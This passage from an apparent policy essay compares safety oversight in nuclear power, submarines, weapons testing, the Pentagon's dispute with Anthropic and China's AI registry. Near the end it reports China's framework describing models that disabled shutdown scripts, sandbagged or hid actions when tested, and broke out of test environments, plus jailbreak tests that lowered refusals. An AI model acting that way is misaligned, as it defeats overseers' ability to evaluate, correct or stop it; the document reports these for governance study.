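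Reactor owners had strong reasons to accept INPO's oversight. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had other B&W reactors shut down for changes, although they had not had an accident. Every owner could see that a competitor's carelessness might cost it a lot of money. Membership could also help owners avoid stricter government rules, and the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's findings into account. Chief executives heard the grades in front of their peers, so a poor grade was embarrassing even though the public never saw it.

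INPO's influence still depended partly on the government. INPO repeatedly criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but the company did not make adequate changes. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticism with the company's board, and the top executives left.

The system does poorly on transparency. Plants speak frankly to INPO because it keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the inspectors are strict with the companies that pay them.

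AI developers share some of the utilities' incentives, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But in 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that lost little by showing another utility how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see commercially valuable methods. The utilities also created INPO only after an accident made their shared risk clear, and they had decades of operating experience to draw on when writing standards.

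### How far famous failures can be trusted

Governments order inquiries after disasters, but when a warning arrives in time, the plant keeps running and there is usually no inquiry. Suppose state programmes lost one warning in a hundred and private companies lost one in ten. A short list of famous accidents could still include one accident from each, and the two systems would look equally bad. Hindsight also distorts the record. The B&W engineer's memo now looks decisive, but in 1978 it was one of many technical concerns that needed attention.

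Secrecy also biases the sample, because it could make secret state programmes look safer than they were. Americans learned about Three Mile Island within hours but didn't learn about the Hanford release for decades, and similar events may still be classified. But historians have studied the Manhattan Project so closely that its small failures are better known than those of most companies.

Cases like these can disprove a general rule but cannot measure how often something happens. Three Mile Island shows that separating the regulator from the promoter is not enough to get warnings to operators, and Chernobyl shows that common ownership is not enough either. Neither accident shows that a state programme must fail at overseeing itself, and the US Navy's reactor programme, which has a strong safety record, is a prominent counterexample to that claim.

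## Case histories of defence procurement

Private companies design and build most American weapons for one customer, the government. The government sets the requirements and pays, and its officials judge whether the product is good enough. Aschenbrenner expects an American AGI project to look much like this, so the record of defence procurement is directly relevant to his proposal.

### A buyer that also wants delivery

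A military service usually begins by writing requirements, such as a vehicle's speed and armour. It then obtains money from Congress, chooses a contractor and appoints a programme manager, the official responsible for cost, schedule and performance. Government inspectors work at the contractor's plant, and testers try the product before the service buys it in quantity. The state can therefore write safety rules into the contract, inspect the factory and refuse to pay, which gives it more power over a private company than most regulators have.

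The programme manager also has reasons not to use this power. A bad test result can delay the programme, which raises its cost and gives Congress a reason to cut it. Improving safety can also reduce performance, as when heavier armour makes a vehicle slower. The contractor wants to deliver and be paid, so it has little reason to ask for a harder test. Hart and colleagues considered weapons suitable for private contractors because a buyer can specify how the weapons must perform, but a specification doesn't protect anyone if the buyer doesn't want to find out that the product fails to meet it.

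### The loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) is the Navy's account to a House committee of the accident and the safety programme that followed it.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique at the time, provided the checks did not delay the vessel. About 14 percent of those joints were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard, but the Thresher went back to sea.

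Nobody knows exactly why the submarine sank. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes. If this account is right, the Navy, as the buyer, had evidence of the widespread defect that led to the sinking but limited its search for it to stay on schedule.

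### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

Certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing. Each worker signs a record of the job, such as a weld form or a pressure-test result. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence" and will not certify a part without them, however good the work was. The contractor and the government office that supervises it then each state formally that the contractor has met the requirements. Auditors inspect a sample of the equipment and records. A senior official reviews the whole package, including any dissenting opinions, before the submarine can begin sea trials. A second review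 follows the trials, and the submarine cannot operate without restrictions until that review is complete.

Certification can also lapse. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition, and crews and shipyards must inspect critical parts at set intervals. Separate audits cover the organisations, including private shipyards and the Navy's headquarters.

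SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices:

| Office | Responsibility | Power over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and performance | Must comply with the technical standards and cannot change them |
| Technical authority | Engineering standards | Decides whether to allow an exception |
| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Audits of everyone who does SUBSAFE work | Must approve the evidence before certification |

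A Navy submarine programme manager who is running late cannot waive a test. In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea gives cost and schedule pressure as one reason the Navy spends so much on checking compliance.

### What the loss record can show

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years between SUBSAFE's creation and Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first 50 years.

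At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. SUBSAFE probably does not explain the whole difference, because the earlier period includes the much cruder boats of the First World War. Still, the Navy kept sending nuclear submarines on deep and demanding patrols, and it has lost no certified submarine in half a century, which is hard to attribute to luck.

It is harder to say which part of SUBSAFE produced this record. Audits began in 1963, but the Navy did not make the safety office an independent organisation until 1985. By then the Navy had noticed a series of incidents and breakdowns in certified components. A review by senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun treating standards as goals. The audits revealed this decline, which a count of sinkings would have missed because the Navy had lost no certified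 submarine in the preceding two decades.

NASA studied the programme in 2002, and its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) noted that the Navy rarely waived requirements and that an organisation independent of programme management verified compliance. In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry. The *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), published that July, suggested that NASA consider giving independent technical and safety organisations larger roles in its decisions. NASA and the Navy are both state bodies that buy from private contractors, so the difference that interested NASA was how the Navy divided authority.

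### Naval reactors

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the submarines' nuclear plants. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s and led it until 1982. It controls each reactor from design and manufacture through crew training to disposal, so it combines the roles of developer and overseer that SUBSAFE keeps separate. Naval Reactors also changed its procedures after the Thresher sank so that crews could restore propulsion more quickly after a reactor shutdown.

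The Navy has run its reactors for thousands of reactor-years and reports no reactor accident. One reason may be that Naval Reactors is independent of the officers who want ships at sea. Its director holds positions in both the Navy and the Energy Department and serves an eight-year term, so an admiral frustrated with the director cannot easily wait for a successor. Its representatives in shipyards report to its headquarters, and ships' captains write to the director about problems with their reactors, so the director hears bad news that a shipyard manager might have softened.

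Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how many near misses there have been. State control cannot explain Naval Reactors' safety record, because the Soviet Navy's reactors were also state-owned and had several fatal accidents, including those aboard the submarines K-19 in 1961 and K-27 in 1968. An AI project that copied Naval Reactors would lack its main technical advantage, decades of experience with a few well-understood designs.

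### The Bradley tests

The US Army had a worse experience with the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. In the early 1980s, the services largely tested their own weapons, and members of Congress from both parties suspected them of making the tests too easy. In 1983, over the Pentagon's objections, Congress created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions.

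The new office had no director until 1985. That August, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Tests that the office monitored had shown that the gun was little better than existing weapons. Here a state buyer stopped its own programme because of independent evidence, though only after spending heavily on it.

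The Army and Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer working in the Pentagon, disagreed about how to test the Bradley, which carries infantry into battle along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. Burton wanted to fire Soviet weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory preferred smaller, controlled tests that would improve its computer models of damage. Its engineers argued that everyone already knew an anti-tank weapon would pierce the armour, so destroying expensive vehicles to prove it would be wasteful. Burton replied that nobody knew what would happen to the soldiers inside after the armour was pierced. He also accused the Army of using rockets with weaker warheads than Soviet troops would have.

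The laboratory's position had some merit, because a model based on many controlled shots may predict results in more situations than a few spectacular explosions can. But the Army was already buying Bradleys in quantity, so a dramatic failure could have threatened the programme, and the people choosing the test method had an interest in avoiding one. The best-known account of the dispute is Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), in which, as in Feynman's stories, the author is the hero.

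The Pentagon tried to transfer Burton during the dispute, and he retired in 1986. Congress held hearings, and the Army carried out more realistic tests. The Army later gave the Bradley more armour and an interior lining to catch fragments. In 1986 Congress also required new combat vehicles to undergo realistic tests of crew protection before full production. Burton got most of the changes he wanted, but he needed allies in Congress to get them, and the dispute ended his career.

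### What made the test office independent

Congress gave the director of DOT&E several protections. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director can give the defense secretary an opinion without first clearing it with the officials who run weapons programmes, and must report to Congress every year. For major weapons, the office approves the test plan and, before full production, tells Congress whether it judges that the tests were adequate and the weapon works. The services cannot quietly drop an unfavourable result, because Congress receives it separately.

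The director cannot stop a purchase, however, and the defense secretary controls the office's staffing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said this would save money and remove duplicated work. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who attributed the decision partly to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a large missile-defence system.

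The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the consequences in 2026. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. According to Scanlon, the staff cuts mean that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness and survivability. The count of 15 does not by itself show the effect of the cuts, since the office might not have overseen all 110 programmes before the cuts either.

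By August 2026, the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation from Hegseth. Officials could still read classified reports, but journalists and outside engineers can no longer look up how a weapon performed.

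Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AI safety board could refuse to let development continue, a power DOT&E lacks. But the board would still be weak if the head of the project could dismiss half its analysts. Congress would have to protect the board's staff and budget as well as its legal mandate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the most recent case, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits that Anthropic wanted to keep on the use of its model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed more than its commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations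 and some intelligence collection.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove the remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats seem inconsistent, because they treat the company as both a danger and essential.

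Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. (The June 2026 order that restricted Anthropic's models was a separate matter.)

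### Two courts, two results

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning in detail.

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement provision that Congress passed after concerns about attacks on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
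| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to function, whatever the motive |
| Motive for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
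| Result | Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | The court upheld the designation |

The laws define a risk differently, so both courts could be right about the definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motive, and they gave different weight to the same technical facts.

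Lin relied on evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She added that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden change. The D.C. Circuit considered future versions, which Anthropic shapes through training and which the Pentagon will eventually need because it cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

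That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for singling the company out.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Officials had planned to move all classified work to other companies' models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would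 probably grant it. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to also appeal Lin's ruling.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and a company that sells aircraft to the Air Force does not choose the targets. A supplier's restrictions could also be dangerous. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request an exception. No commander would want to depend on getting permission that way.

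Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either prohibited use. On this view, the dispute was over who decides which uses are allowed. But if the Pentagon did not want to do these things, a written promise not to would hardly have constrained it.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the developer was well placed to know how the model fails. It also argued that AI makes it possible to monitor people in ways that legislators did not foresee, so surveillance can be lawful simply because the law is out of date. Anthropic said it accepted the military's right to make military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

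Anthropic's position is weak because nobody elected the company, and its owners or managers can drop a contractual limit whenever they change their minds, without the public having a say. A principled refusal also has commercial consequences. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. However, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

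Congress could settle much of this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and elected representatives would have chosen them in public. Until Congress does this, the choice is between limits set by the executive branch, which also wants to use the technology, and limits set by the companies selling it.

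### How a state customer changes safeguards

Government work had changed Claude's safeguards well before the dispute. The commercial version's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The government version only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Some loosening makes sense for expert users. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But under the government arrangement, Anthropic will not learn of misuse or dangerous failures unless the government reports them. In exchange, the Pentagon adds its own tests before it approves a model. Those tests can protect the Pentagon from a bad model, but they do not protect outsiders if a good model is misused.

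The dispute also shows how weak one supplier's refusal can be. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. Bostrom acknowledged this weakness in his dual veto. OpenAI did not necessarily give up every safeguard, since its agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed that layer as theatre in an internal memo, but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

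The penalty may influence companies that were not part of the dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, seventeen former national security officials from both parties wrote that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). These predictions will be hard to test, because a contractor that quietly drops a safeguard to avoid trouble will leave little evidence.

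Private ownership did help Anthropic defend its safeguards. The company could refuse the government's order, publish its reasons and sue, and a judge made officials produce their evidence. The head of a government laboratory who objected to the same order could have resigned or complained to Congress, but would have had no contract to refuse. Government officials were also divided in how they treated Anthropic. While the Pentagon was calling the company a security risk, other officials were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, to protect critical software.

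One dispute under one defense secretary cannot establish how state customers usually behave, and this one concerned how the military may use a model, not whether the model is safe to build. The Navy, by contrast, used its power as a customer to make shipyards more careful. The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. A flooded submarine kills the Navy's own sailors, and many of the designers and managers responsible for it go along on its sea trials. Mass surveillance would mostly harm people who have no part in the contract. The Bradley fits this explanation less well because its crews were the Army's own soldiers, although the officials who resisted the tests would not be riding in it themselves.

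## Document and interview studies of China's algorithm registry

Companies need acceptance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before they offer a chatbot to the public. The CAC therefore tests models that it neither builds nor buys, whereas the Pentagon tests models because it wants to use them. The CAC does this through an algorithm registry that it set up for services such as news feeds and later adapted to generative AI. Studies of the registry can show what a state learns about private developers when it controls their access to the market.

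### From a notice after launch to a test before it

The CAC created the registry under a regulation that took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees next. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people had 10 working days after launch to file a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment. Officials might therefore learn of a service only after people had started using it.

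In July 2023 the government issued binding measures on generative AI, which require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 regulation. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reports that officials kept the simple 2022 procedure but also added a much stricter one that is not apparent from either text. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology policy.) One Chinese lawyer explained that the practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

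| | Algorithm registration | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Algorithms that could influence public opinion | Generative AI products open to the public |
| Timing | Up to 10 working days after launch, under the 2022 rules | Before launch |
| Do officials test the product? | No, they mainly review documents | Yes, often in several rounds |
| Difficulty, according to lawyers | Largely a formality | Much harder |
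| Where officials publish it | The registry's website | Provincial announcements, which the CAC compiles |

A public chatbot usually goes through both procedures. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can register with a local office instead.

### One chatbot's route to the public

A Chinese company that wants to offer its own language model as a public chatbot begins with the ordinary registration. In an online form, it gives the name and source of each training data set and states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It also uploads a self-assessment of the algorithm's security.

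For the large-model filing, it submits a further security self-assessment, its service agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set the requirements for most of this since November 2025. The company has to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. It needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic discrimination to breaches of privacy. The company then has to reach the following marks:

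| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, inspected by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

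The chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether.

A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and a crude insult counts as much as a dangerous instruction. If one risk accounts for 1 percent of the questions, the chatbot can fail every question about that risk and lose only one percentage point. This scoring may be good enough for common, minor harms, but a test of whether a model helps people make weapons would need its own, much higher pass mark.

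The company next creates test accounts so provincial officials can question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC outsources this testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. If the chatbot gives an answer the testers dislike, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, perhaps several times. Once the testers are satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing, and the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. Officials seem to stay in touch with the company after launch, as they do with social media platforms.

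### Where this account comes from

The rule texts explain little of this, so researchers have had to reconstruct the procedure from other sources. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examined the first 30 public filings. Most were a single page of short answers with almost no useful detail. The social media company Weibo, for example, gave an explanation that an outsider could have guessed: it ranks trending topics by adding up how much people search for, discuss and share them, then multiplying by an interaction rate.

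Sheehan and Du learned more from the registry's user manual, which contains screenshots of the form that companies fill in. The screenshots show the questions about data sets and personal information, which the public versions leave out. But the manual doesn't show the pages on risk prevention, and it predates the large-model filing.

Bit Wise's account of the newer procedure draws on Chinese policy documents, legal commentary, and interviews with several lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had guided AI companies through the process, so they knew at first hand what officials asked for, but they could only report the company's side. Their accounts conflict on whether companies start the large-model filing themselves or wait for the CAC to request it, and on whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward documents to Beijing. Practice may vary between provinces.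 The lawyers also said the procedure could change within three months, so some details from 2024 are probably out of date.

### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about how much power the filing gives the regulator. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The difference matters for the capacity to pause, because an office that only keeps a register would know about a dangerous model but, unlike a licensing authority, could not keep it off the market.

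Zhang's description may be accurate for the ordinary registration, and Sheehan's for the large-model filing. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's evidence favours Sheehan's, since officials get access before launch and can block a product that does not satisfy them. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But some companies may have to keep doing this for a long time, and an indefinite delay is much like a refusal for a startup whose competitors are already online.

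The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often it rejects them. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed the filing process. The rest had not necessarily been rejected. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

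According to Stanford Law School, which hosted a talk by Zhang, she argues more broadly that the Chinese government uses law strategically to help its AI industry grow. A government could do this and still require licenses. In August 2024, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies, but he did not offer to abolish it.

### The growth in filings

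By August 2024, companies had completed 190 large-model filings. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, with another 435 applications registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing the filings of September and October. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications. (Qian's collection of more than 6,000 records is larger, presumably because it includes ordinary algorithm registrations.)

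New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full reviews to high-risk models. The CAC may have found more testers since then, or it may be testing each model less thoroughly, but the filing counts don't show which.

### What officials learn and what they miss

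The CAC learns things about private developers that many governments do not. It sees which data sets a company says it used and the company's own assessment, and it can put questions to the product before its public release. A legislature in a market-led country could require the same disclosures and pre-release access.

However, Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry did not give the government access to algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed. They also doubted that the CAC had enough experts to understand everything it received. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language.

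The CAC has not published what its testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the questions focus on content. The national standards that China completed in 2025 similarly address current harms rather than emerging risks from frontier models, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI. A chatbot could therefore pass every political question and still be able to help an attacker break into a hospital's network, and the known procedure would not reliably detect this.

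Some models never reach the testers. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On that wording, a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it. The exemption is less clear for enterprise products, since industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes ask for filings for those too. A company can also launch abroad while it waits for approval at home. The CAC also loses control of open-weight models after their release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

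The registry may also miss model updates. The 2023 measures require companies to amend their filings when something changes, but the CAC's latest notice lists only one amended filing in two months, against 133 new ones. Chinese developers improve their models much more often than that. Some may file a new version as a new service, and the notice may list only changes to published details such as a product's name. If neither explanation holds, many companies have replaced the model that officials tested with a stronger one under the same filing.

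The registry does poorly on transparency. A user can look up a chatbot's filing number and confirm that officials accepted it, but cannot find out how the chatbot scored or what the company had to change.

### State-backed testing outside the registry

Other Chinese institutions do test for more dangerous capabilities. The most active is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for hallucinations, faulty code and whether they would help with cyberattacks. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of their attempts. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the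 safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. All three companies knew the filing process well, but it had evidently not led them to build strong defences against this kind of misuse.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT anonymizes most of its results. A hospital choosing among the 15 models could not tell which two to avoid. Companies also register voluntarily for CAICT's regular tests, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. Anonymity probably persuades more companies to take part but also removes most of the public pressure to improve.

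In February 2026 CAICT expanded its tests to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It announced tests on only some of these subjects for the first half of the year, and AI Safety in China could not determine when CAICT would test the rest. The ministry started work on a further benchmark in July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, so it may mostly measure what companies already have to check.

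China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name describes it as a research network, began work in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that there was little public information about it. It has no known power to make a company submit a model.

The CAC is in the opposite position, with the power to block a launch but limited technical expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing frontier models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the capacity to evaluate those models. The problem is therefore hard to blame on either state-directed or market-led development.

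In March 2026, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on AI safety that could narrow the gap in China. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team and a police research institute. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the group has the expertise that the CAC seems to lack, but the head of an AI developer will lead its work on rules for the industry.

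### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese regulators began writing about losing control of AI before they began testing for it. In September 2024 TC260, working under the CAC's guidance, wrote in its AI Safety Governance Framework that it could not rule out future AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

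TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as reported in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes behaviours that models have reportedly shown. Some disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others deliberately performed worse, or concealed their actions, after recognising that they were in a test. Some broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and that the speed and direction of progress may escape human control.

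If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, a CAC official with a test account may see only its best behaviour. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find their safeguards hard to audit, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework has limited force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards and regulations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has been in no hurry to follow its generative AI rules with new binding law and relies on the framework's annual updates to keep its influence. Version 3.0 also lists promoting innovation as the first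 priority.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping also referred to "loss of control" in a speech at China's main AI conference, apparently his first mention of it as a risk specific to AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that this does not show that he shares foreign safety researchers' worries about models with goals of their own. CAICT seems less alarmed, having given loss of control a medium-to-low priority in November 2025 because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

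In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide to grading and responding to AI incidents, though AI Safety in China notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

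The Chinese government's capacity to stop development before a product exists is less clear. Zhou Hui, a senior scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. His proposal suggests that no explicit power to do so exists yet. The government has so much informal power over companies that it could surely stop a training run anyway, but it would first need to know that something was wrong.

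China checks a chatbot's political answers before launch but largely trusts researchers to report the most serious dangers. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed this reliance in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank. According to ChinAI, she said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and mainly relies on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government." This is one expert's description, but it fits what the lawyers and the national standard indicate about the registry.

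### The duty to report software flaws

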